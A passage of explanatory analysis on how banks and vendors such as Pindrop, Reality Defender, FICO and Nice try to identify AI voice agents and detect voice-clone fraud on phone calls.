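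An ordinary phone call carries no such signature from an agent. In March 2026 Pindrop told Semafor that it was working on tools to distinguish good agents from bad but would not give details. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that by October the company had a product, BotStopper, which is meant to establish which agent is calling, whom it represents and what it may do. These are the right things to check, but doing so presumably depends on agents' makers and customers registering that information. If an agent were not registered, the bank would have little more than a synthetic voice to judge by.

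Reality Defender's product checks the audio for traces of synthesis earlier in the call, before the caller joins the queue. The company says it works across the full range of synthesis techniques, but that is hard to reconcile with detectors' poor benchmark results on unfamiliar fakes. The product would also flag both a customer's AI agent and a thief's voice clone, so the bank would still need a rule for handling them.

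FICO, an analytics company, plans to combine Pindrop's risk score for a call with other data when a customer applies for an account or makes a wire transfer. This resembles the gate in the bank example. Nice, which makes contact-centre software, has put Pindrop's checks in front of its AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Competitors to collaborators*. At the client's request, Nice sends a copy of the incoming call to Pindrop, whose software assesses the voice, the device and the caller's behaviour while the caller talks to the AI agent and then to a person. The conversation can continue during the analysis because the software works on a copy, but a payment should still wait for the score.
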